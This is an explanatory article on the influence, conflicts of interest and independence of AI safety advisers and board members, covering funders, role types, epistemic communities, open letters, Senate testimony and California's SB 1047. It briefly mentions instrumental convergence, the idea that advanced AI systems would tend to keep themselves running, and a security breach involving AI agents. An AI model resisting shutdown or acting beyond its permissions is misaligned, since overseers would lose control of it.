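# Policy advisers and board members in AI safety and governance: public influence, conflicts of interest and independence

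## Advisers, board members and the organisations they serve

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems, through technical means and through the practices of the organisations that build and use them. AI governance is the related work on laws, standards and institutions. Non-profits, university centres, companies and government bodies work on both, and many of them have part-time advisers or board members from outside their full-time staff. These people often have a main job elsewhere, and may also testify to legislators, write for newspapers or help to draft bills. How much they affect policy, and whose interests they serve, depends first on what each post allows them to do.

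### The organisations

The best-known philanthropic funder in the field is Coefficient Giving of San Francisco, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving said it had given more than $4 billion across all causes since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with "navigating transformative AI". Transformer discloses in the article that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder.

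The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University in Washington. It opened in 2019 with a large grant from Open Philanthropy and writes mainly for people who make security policy. University centres usually have no governing board of their own. The university's board is legally responsible for them, and any board a centre lists on its website is likely to be advisory. RAND, a think tank, is a separate non-profit corporation with its own governing board. It grew out of a US military research project in the 1940s, and federal agencies still pay for most of its work.

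The Center for AI Safety, also in San Francisco, does technical research, but outsiders know it mainly as a campaign group, especially for a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is a separate organisation because American tax law limits lobbying by charities whose donors can deduct their gifts. A sister organisation whose donors get no deduction can lobby much more.

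The US government has its own specialists at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. The center tests AI models and deals with the companies that make them, including Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The center's head reports to more senior officials, not to a board of directors.

### Six roles

Directors, the members of a governing board, vote on budgets and strategy, and they choose and can dismiss the chief executive. They owe the organisation two legal duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to decide in the organisation's interest, even when it conflicts with their own interest or another employer's.

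A trustee holds powers on behalf of a stated purpose. For example, the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect directors of the company. The term is confusing because British charities and many American universities also use it for members of their governing boards, who have the powers and duties of directors.

An adviser gives advice without the power to decide. Members of an advisory board are advisers in this sense. The organisation invites them, can stop inviting them, and may ignore their advice. Some meet every month and read drafts, while others only let the organisation list their names on its website.

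An official expert panel, such as the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee in the United States, advises a government. Its members may vote only on the wording of their advice, which the government can decline. On American panels, some members serve as experts who owe the government their own independent judgement, while others openly represent an industry, a union or some other group.

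Funded fellows work in public offices, but their salaries come from outside. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, for example, places fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Part-time government advisers work for the government directly. In the United States, most of them are special government employees, who can work up to 130 days in any 365-day period and keep an outside job.

The usual arrangements, mainly American, look like this. Charters and contracts differ in detail.

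| Role | Who appoints and can remove the holder | Vote | Pay | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Members or shareholders; at many non-profits, the sitting board | Yes; it binds the organisation | Usually none at a charity; fees and often shares at a company | Care and loyalty to the organisation |
| Trustee | Whoever the trust's founding document names, often the other trustees | Yes, within the trust's powers | Depends on the document | The trust's purpose or beneficiaries |
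| Advisory board member | Chief executive or board, at will | No | Often none; sometimes a fee or shares | Only what a contract sets, such as confidentiality |
| Member of an official expert panel | President, minister or agency head | On the panel's advice only | Expenses, sometimes a daily fee | The public body, unless the member represents a group |
| Funded fellow | The fellowship selects; the host office accepts and can end the placement | No | Salary or stipend from the fellowship | The host office in daily work, plus a contract with the fellowship |
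| Part-time government adviser | Minister or agency head | No | Government, often by the day; sometimes none | The government |

A vote is only a rough guide to influence. A fellow with no vote may have more influence than a director of a small charity, who may cast four votes a year on matters that nobody outside the charity notices. The fellow may spend every working day in the office of a legislator who has to take a position on AI and has nobody else to ask. The fellow is also the only one of the six whose pay regularly comes from a body other than the one that directs the work.

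### Why the same names recur

Overlapping appointments would arise even without favouritism. Suppose forty organisations each want five directors and five advisers who understand both machine learning and public policy. If only 150 people have the knowledge and time to fill those 400 seats, each holds between two and three on average. These numbers are invented, but any new field with more seats than experienced people to fill them will have overlapping appointments.

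Appointing someone familiar also takes less effort than vetting a stranger, as the independent researcher Alex Altair told Transformer after sorting through applications to his own team. Funders already know the people they have funded before. Many people in the field also know each other because they live in London or around San Francisco Bay, where colleagues are often friends or housemates.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), is linked through its staff and history to AI companies, funders and a government office. According to Transformer, its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier AI companies, and it hired people who had worked for the funders Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy and for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. METR started as a project of the Alignment Research Center,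 whose founder, Paul Christiano, had earlier worked at OpenAI and was head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation when Transformer published its article. Each move is easily explained by the person's skills, but together they mean that an evaluator, the companies whose models it evaluates, a funder and a government office all contain people who know one another from earlier jobs. Transformer's sources thought that people generally handled the resulting tensions in good faith, but the article concluded that the ties create at least the appearance of a conflict of interest.

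### Epistemic communities

Political scientists call expert networks of this sort epistemic communities. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" who can also claim authority over policy-relevant knowledge. In Haas's account, members may come from several disciplines but share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem and which policies would change it, a standard for judging whether a claim is sound, and a joint practical project that they expect to improve human welfare.

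Haas's explanation of their influence starts from uncertainty. A government that learns of a possible hole in the ozone layer does not know what the damage would be or what a ban on certain chemicals would achieve, so it cannot tell where its national interest lies. Raw data will not help much without an account of how the process works and what would probably follow from each course of action. Officials therefore turn to specialists and hand some of the work over to them. If the specialists then gain posts inside ministries and international secretariats, their way of seeing the problem can outlast the original request for advice. Most of the six roles can bring specialists inside such institutions, and the fellow and the part-time adviser enter them most directly.

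Haas thought that experts had limited influence. He drew on John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, in which agreement among economists influenced policy only on questions fairly removed from political conflict. To distinguish influence from coincidence, the contributors to the special issue compared how policymakers in one country behaved over time, and compared countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. Studies of influence in AI policy seldom meet that standard.

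In this theory, close ties can both strengthen and weaken a community's influence. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, hypothesised that the more cohesive a community is internally, the more it will influence policy. If so, the dense connections that worry outsiders also help make the network effective. But Cross also argued that an epistemic community's policy goals follow from its expertise, unlike those of a lobby, which has a fixed agenda, or a corporation, which pursues its own interest. The community loses authority, on this account, once its audience suspects another motive. A financial tie can therefore damage an expert's influence even when it has not affected the expert's judgement.

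*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) argued that the framework fits the AI field because researchers had access to senior people in companies and governments, the subject was technical enough for expertise to count, and the community had tried to shape the terms of the debate early. In work that Cross reviews, Anthony Zito found that expert communities in the European Union had their best chances of influence at the start of policymaking. *Activism by the AI Community* also recorded the doubts of sceptics, who questioned whether experts on military AI were united enough to repeat what American arms-control specialists had done for the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles.

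### How the AI safety community formed

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton University, is the fullest attempt to apply the idea to AI safety. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one epistemic community. Its members draw on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with given resources; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future; and the study of existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival.

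The work began in 2022, when Ahmed wanted to know how a surge of capital from the FTX Future Fund would affect a community that was already close-knit and well placed. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had set up the fund as a philanthropic body. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some of its grants released computer science professors from a semester's teaching, and that recipients could take the money without asking what larger project lay behind it. FTX collapsed in November 2022, but the community kept growing. In a podcast interview, Overthink's *Episode 101*, Ahmed described starting from the Future Fund and the website of 80,000 Hours. The published study, which is qualitative, examines four places where the community recruits people and produces knowledge. The seminar page of Princeton CITP, the research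 centre where the team worked, lists these as online community-building, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

Online community-building covers both web forums and careers advice. 80,000 Hours ranks the world's problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and lists jobs that address the highest-ranked ones. Ahmed told Overthink that these jobs have come to include posts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. The study opens with an imagined undergraduate who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company and only later notices how much one community has shaped that path. People who follow this path can easily move into advisory posts, since the advisers organisations invite are often people who followed it a few years earlier.

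Forecasting produces numbers, such as the year in which AI might match human abilities or the probability of a catastrophe. People can quote these numbers in a speech or a newspaper article without the argument that produced them. Prize competitions influence people outside the community by paying for answers to questions that the organisers have chosen, and they can bring newcomers in.

Research is the hardest of the four to assess. Much of it first appears on forums or as unreviewed papers, where colleagues respond within days. Defenders of this practice say that ordinary journals are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in this field. The drawback is that the people who judge a claim tend to share the assumptions behind it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety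 and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Navaie coded ten papers on alignment, the problem of keeping an AI system's goals compatible with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim, although nine discussed their remaining risks or uncertainties in some substance. The study is a pilot, with a single coder and a sample so small that the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent.

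Ahmed and her colleagues make a good case that the community exists and that its parts reinforce one another. Their study is weaker evidence that the community is unusual. They started from one donor's grants and one movement's careers site, where connected people are to be expected, and they deliberately left the rival AI ethics community, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination, out of their detailed analysis. A later paper, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), supplies part of the missing comparison. It analysed the links among more than 6,000 papers and found that researchers in both safety and ethics work mostly with their own side, with only fragile connections between the two. Ahmed's study shows that members of the community are in a position to be heard by lawmakers, but it doesn't measure their effect on legislation.

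Ahmed and her co-authors also have a point of view. Ahmed told Overthink that institutions "so quickly fell for this hype", though she added that most of the people she had interviewed were very earnest. The study appeared in a special issue of *First Monday*. Jenna Burrell, who edited the issue with Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's papers. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers elsewhere had resisted work that explicitly discussed power in the AI field, and that the editors wanted a more supportive process. That may be so, but review by sympathetic colleagues is very close to what critics object to on the AI safety forums.

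The law professor Kevin Frazier gave a partial reply in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024). He accepted that there is a community, but pointed out that its members come from many countries and disciplines and include people who would lose money if regulation slowed AI down. He also doubted its power, since an open letter calling for a moratorium on AI development had drawn headlines without slowing development. Frazier works in the field himself, and his biography lists him as a director of the Center for Law and AI Risk. He assessed the community's influence in May 2024, before the main American state laws on frontier AI. The variety of members is better evidence against the charge that everyone thinks alike than against concerns about money, because people from different countries and disciplines can still depend on the same funder.

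The more general reply is that every new speciality starts this way. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, one of the field's earliest organisations, opened with a seed grant that could pay a few people for three years, as Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* recounts. Its founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, needed people who would work on questions without an established method, and one of his first hires was Anders Sandberg, a fellow member of an online community that Bostrom had joined in the 1990s. He probably had few other places to look. Transformer makes the same allowance for AI safety as a whole, which was isolated and had few recruits for close to a decade. It also notes that university academics date one another so often that couples' difficulty in finding posts at the same institution has its own name, the "two-body problem".

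This is a fair account of how the ties began, but it applies less as the field grows. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. An organisation that wants a new director or adviser has far more people to choose from than Bostrom had. Funding may not have spread out as quickly. Stan (2026) reported in September 2026, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that Redwood Research, a non-profit that had investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's AI agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

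## How advisers take part in public debate

An adviser who testifies to a committee or writes for a newspaper may be reporting what the evidence shows, arguing for a law, or both, and audiences often can't tell which. The usual terms for distinguishing these roles come from Roger Pielke, an American political scientist who studies how governments use science.

### Pielke's four roles

*Making sense of science in policy and politics* sets out four roles for experts, which Pielke developed in his book *The Honest Broker*. The pure scientist does research and takes no interest in how anyone uses it. Pielke doubts that such a person exists for long, because funders usually expect research to matter to somebody. The science arbiter answers factual questions for a decision maker, as the expert committees of national academies do. The issue advocate uses evidence to argue for a particular policy,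 and so tries to narrow the range of choices, often to one. The honest broker clarifies or widens the range of choices and leaves the decision to others. Pielke compares this role to a travel website, which lists the available flights without telling anyone where to go.

When a government is deciding what to do about frontier AI, an arbiter might tell it whether a particular model can help a novice make a pathogen. An advocate might urge it to license developers. A broker might compare licensing with liability rules, compulsory disclosure and no new law, and explain the likely drawbacks of each.

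Which role suits an adviser depends on how far people agree about goals and how certain the facts are. In Pielke's example of an approaching tornado, everyone in its path wants to survive, so knowing where it is heading largely settles what to do. In his other example, national abortion policy, medical facts cannot settle the disagreement about values, so an expert who joins the debate must either argue for an outcome or set out the options. That choice depends partly on one's idea of democracy. According to a review of the book in American Scientist, experts in the view Pielke names after James Madison compete for their side like any other interest group, while in the view he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, they clarify the options so that others can choose.

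Most AI policy debates are more like the debate over abortion, where people's values conflict, than a decision about whether to shelter from a tornado, where people share a goal and need information. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that they fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other seeing it as an agent that people may be unable to control. While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the arguments and could shrink as experts learn them, but disagreement about how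 much risk is worth taking for a given benefit probably won't.

Pielke thinks advocacy is essential to democracy and tells his students he doesn't mind which role they choose. He warns only against the stealth issue advocate, who pushes a policy while claiming just to report the science. He also thinks committees make better arbiters and brokers than individuals, because every individual has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a policy.

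A common objection is that nobody can report evidence neutrally, because somebody has to choose which questions to ask and which studies to count. For example, Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, points out that the International AI Safety Report, the main official review of evidence about the risks of general-purpose AI, can draw on work that has not been peer reviewed. Its writers judge each source by its originality, its impact, and how openly it sets out its methods, limitations and opposing views, whereas reviewers in public health generally score evidence with a fixed system called GRADE. Admitting only peer-reviewed work would have excluded much AI safety research and most of what AI companies publish about their own models, but admitting other work gives more weight to people who publish quickly and outside journals.

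Pielke's criticisms of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, strengthen the objection. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, he accused the panel of stealth advocacy through the assumptions in its analysis. The panel is the kind of committee he recommends, with several rounds of outside review, so if it fails his standard, perhaps no body fully meets it.

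A document can fall well short of perfect neutrality and still be much more useful than an advocacy pamphlet to readers who disagree about policy. The climate panel ties its terms for uncertainty to numerical scales, and Bommasani adds that the panel's reports include comments from dissenting authors and reviewers. A reader who rejects the panel's assumptions can at least find them.

### Yoshua Bengio as chair and signatory

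Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, shared the Turing Award in computing for his work on neural networks. He chaired the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Bommasani counts 96 expert authors, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations. The report they wrote for the Paris summit in early 2025 gathers evidence and makes no policy recommendations. In Pielke's terms, its authors acted mainly as arbiters.

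Bengio is also an advocate. In March 2023 he signed a letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their largest models, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), published by Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. Two months later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He signed both before governments chose him to lead the report. In October 2025, after the report was published, he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a call to prohibit the development of AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In March 2026 he endorsed a declaration whose principles include criminal penalties for some AI executives.

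He isn't a stealth advocate by Pielke's definition, because he advocates under his own name. The governments that chose him could have known his views, and few people qualified to be chair would have had no opinions on AI risk. He also could not write the report alone, since it had 96 authors and an international panel.

The signatories of the superintelligence statement want the prohibition to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely. Bommasani argues that AI policy has no established process for forming a scientific consensus, though the International AI Safety Report identifies areas where one already exists. The United Nations has since created its own scientific panel on AI, but its function was unclear when he wrote. For now, the closest thing to an official source for judging whether the signatories' condition has been met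 is the International AI Safety Report, whose chair, Bengio, signed the statement. That is a reason for someone else to make the final judgment, though not a reason to think Bengio would misreport the state of the science.

One person can probably be both an advocate and a neutral adviser if the neutral work is done by a group and has its own checks. A sole author who did both would be harder to trust. In either case, the audience needs to know whether a statement is the panel's finding or the speaker's own view. A legislator who hears "the chair of the International AI Safety Report supports this" could easily think the report supports it too. The audience also needs to know what the speaker has already signed on the subject, and it helps to know how many other experts agree.

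### Testimony

At a legislative hearing, the committee invites the witnesses, sets the subject and asks the questions. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. She analysed about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, grouping statements into themes to find what the participants took for granted.

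Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, and at one point puts its share at ten of sixteen. Her own list of 21 witnesses supports a weaker claim. She classes eight of them simply as technology industry, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Three more, including Bengio, appear under both industry and research. Another two had left the industry, including Helen Toner of CSET, a former director of OpenAI. The remaining eight were academics, media executives and trade representatives, and a state official. The industry's share is therefore between 38 and 62 per cent, depending on whether one counts people like Bengio and Toner.

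She found that participants widely assumed that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies' success in AI serves American values. The belief in large benefits extended well beyond the companies. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and prominent advocate of AI safety, estimated the value of general human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Senators tended to drop caveats when they repeated the claims. Altman said OpenAI hoped to build tools that would help cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. At the next hearing Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

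The belief that AI is unstoppable affected how Senator Blumenthal received one of the experts' main proposals, a pause in AI development. Bengio and Russell, who had both signed the pause letter four months earlier, testified at the July 2023 hearing he chaired. Blumenthal acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause but said, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the situation to a gold rush. The signatories had his attention, but they did not persuade him that a pause was feasible.

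Leach believes that senators took up these assumptions from industry witnesses. She provides good evidence that most people at the hearings shared the assumptions, but much weaker evidence of where they got them. In some of her examples, the senator spoke before the witness. She quotes William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Senator Chris Coons also raised his worry about AI built on Chinese Communist values at the first hearing, before Dally or the start-up founder Rijul Gupta, whom Leach quotes on competition with China, had testified. The senators may have learned these ideas from earlier meetings with companies, or from the news. To show influence, a researcher would need to compare the senators' beliefs before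 and after the testimony, which is the sort of comparison over time that Haas's contributors made.

### Open letters

Signing an open letter takes an expert almost no effort, because somebody else writes the text. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, organised three of the best-known letters and declarations on AI, and the Center for AI Safety organised another. The German broadcaster DW reported in 2023, citing the European Union's transparency register, that Elon Musk was the Future of Life Institute's main funder.

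| Text | Form | Main demand | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A letter of several paragraphs | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, or else a government moratorium | About 31,800 people, including many AI researchers |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | One sentence of 22 words | That the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority; no particular measure | AI scientists, other academics, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
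| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | One sentence with two conditions | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Scientists, former officials, religious leaders, actors and broadcasters |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 33 principles under five headings | The same prohibition, plus off-switches, safety tests for chatbots, labels on AI content, liability for developers and much else | Trade unions, faith and family groups, campaign groups, and individuals from left and right |

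Bengio and Russell signed all four. Whether most other people could sign a statement depended on how much it would require of them. The pause letter, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), would have stopped the main work of the leading companies for six months. It also listed many measures for governments, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI. The extinction statement included neither the pause nor these measures, which is probably why company heads could sign it. Meta's leaders still did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

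People who sign the same short statement can still disagree. Chase Hardin of the Future of Life Institute collected signatories' comments on the superintelligence statement in a press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). Bengio wrote about what scientists must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry saw no need to develop it at all. Russell said that the proposal was not a ban or even a moratorium "in the usual sense", although the sentence he had signed called for a prohibition. They agreed that nobody should build superintelligence now, but did not clearly agree on whether anyone ever should.

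The declaration has the opposite problem, because it covers so much. In the version that the institute published, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signatories agree only "with the spirit of" the principles. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, added a note on the declaration's website that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work. A reader therefore can't infer that Bengio supports all 33 principles, including the one on criminal penalties. The Future of Life Institute likewise warned in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its explanations of the pause letter did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

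The kind of people who sign has changed too. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement promoted its authority by listing Turing Award winners and writers of standard textbooks. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) instead stresses breadth, with Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, beside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and the American Federation of Teachers beside evangelical leaders. Such a coalition may well carry more weight with elected politicians, but its support gives outsiders less evidence about the science, because a teachers' union has no special knowledge of whether anyone can control a superintelligent machine.

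No pause followed the first letter, as Frazier noted. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the two 2023 texts. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. These data are evidence only about the wider public, since they would miss a letter's effect on a minister or a legislative aide.

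The organisers have also cited polls, which need careful reading. Hardin's release on the superintelligence statement quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll in the release found that 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development of AI, and Tegmark's figure appears to be everyone else. On the question closest to the statement, a clear majority of 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

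### Opinion articles, interviews and the distraction argument

Experts choose their own words in an opinion article, although an editor usually decides whether to run it and chooses the headline. In an interview, the journalist chooses the questions and which answers to print. Both formats favour claims that are easy to shorten. An expert's probability of catastrophe fits into a headline, but the assumptions behind it, such as whether governments will intervene, usually do not.

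Opinion pages have also carried the best-known complaint about expert warnings, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted and discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two critics of the AI industry, made a similar case in *Scientific American* the same year. Some critics add that the focus on speculative dangers suits technology companies because it draws attention away from what their products do now. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also called the apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, though it would not rule out a catastrophe. The article argues that neither side describes the position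 of poorer countries well. One of its examples is political misinformation in Kenya, which predates large language models.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make people less worried about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.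 The questions varied somewhat between experiments.

The existential headlines modestly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms mostly did not fall. The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, readers of these headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

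Hoes and Gilardi's findings are fairly strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or misinformation. But many critics are worried about how institutions use their time and money. A survey participant can rate every risk highly, while a Senate subcommittee has limited time for hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. Hoes and Gilardi did not test this concern, and it would be difficult to test with a survey.

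The hearings Leach studied offer a small test of this claim. Two of the six dealt with journalism and election deepfakes, both present concerns, so the warnings about superintelligence at the earlier hearings did not take over the agenda. Leach thinks senators neglected existing harms, but she mainly blames the promise of future benefits. She argues that optimists' claims that AI would cure diseases and slow climate change made existing harms seem acceptable. Her study is limited evidence because it covers only one subcommittee, and it does not address how foundations divide their grants.

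### Whether expert warnings change minds

Hoes and Gilardi's participants read headlines, and the experiments did not test whether a named expert would have been more persuasive. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied an expert speaking in person. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

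The median estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The question asked people to assume that AI companies would go on largely unimpeded. The median exaggerates the rise, because respondents chose from seven ranges and a few changed answers can move the median up a range. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 respondents did not change their answer. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

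There was no control group, and people who choose to spend an evening at a talk about whether everyone may die are not typical. Their median before the talk was ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues asked them nearly the same question without the assumption about unimpeded companies. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some of the audience may have felt that a higher answer was expected of them. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so he had an interest in finding that the talk worked. The second survey came straight after the event, so it can't show whether anyone still held the new view a month later. Even so, the difference between newcomers and experts is plausible, because people who have already heard the arguments have less reason to change their answers when they hear them again.

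In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages on six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the strongest and weakest in each set. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds, the age group that ranked it highest.

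The method ranks the six themes against each other, so one had to come last even if all six would have moved people. It also records what people say would move them, and few of those who say they would write to a legislator do so. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations and wanted to know how to mobilise the public, which gives them a reason to find the right answer and perhaps also to prefer a clear one. One of their employers, the Seismic Foundation, later endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which includes a section on children, families and human relationships and a call for democratic support before AI transforms work. This closely matches the researchers' advice, though a coalition of parents' groups and trade unions would probably have written something similar without it.

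The two results are compatible, because a talk like Soares's might raise a newcomer's estimate of the danger and still leave that person more likely to write to a senator about a child's chatbot.

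## How advisers shape legislation

People who advise AI organisations or sit on their boards can affect a law in five main ways. They can set the agenda by persuading a legislator that a problem needs a bill. They can also draft text for a legislator or an official body, serve on an expert group that a government commissions, supply evidence to officials, or lend credibility to a bill's supporters or opponents, who then quote them. Agenda-setting mostly happens in conversation and leaves few records. The other four usually leave documents, which show that somebody gave advice but not whether the law would have been different without it. California's two attempts to regulate frontier AI, in 2024 and 2025, involved all five.

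### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, authored Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). The blog Astral Codex Ten gives two accounts of how he became interested in AI. The New York Times traced the idea to "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where Wiener had heard researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discuss the technology. The blog's author adds that his former girlfriend explained AI risk to the senator and heard some months later that he was thinking about how to help. Both accounts may be true, but neither shows that Wiener would otherwise have ignored the subject. Most of the blog's history of the bill comes from anonymous supporters, and the blog's author also supported the bill.

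In California a bill's author is a legislator, while its sponsors are outside groups that help develop and promote it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit. The blog Astral Codex Ten credits them with many of the bill's details but gives only one specific example, that Economic Security Project Action came up with CalCompute, a public computing cluster on which academics could train AI models. The blog's author supposes that the Center for AI Safety supplied technical expertise, but the bill's published text does not identify who wrote which clause. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, faced criticism over his stake in the AI security company Gray Swan.

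The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It required developers to take reasonable care not to create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from certain weapons, at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or harm of similar severity. Before training began, developers had to be able to shut the model down completely. They also had to publish a redacted safety plan, hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general.

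Both sides looked for respected allies. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic came to favor it after Wiener adopted some of its suggestions. The best-documented case of borrowed credibility involves Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had founded an AI start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill. Li argued in *Fortune* magazine that the shutdown requirement would greatly damage open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. According to a report quoted by Astral Codex Ten, members of Congress cited her article in a letter, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi cited it in a statement calling Li California's top AI academic.

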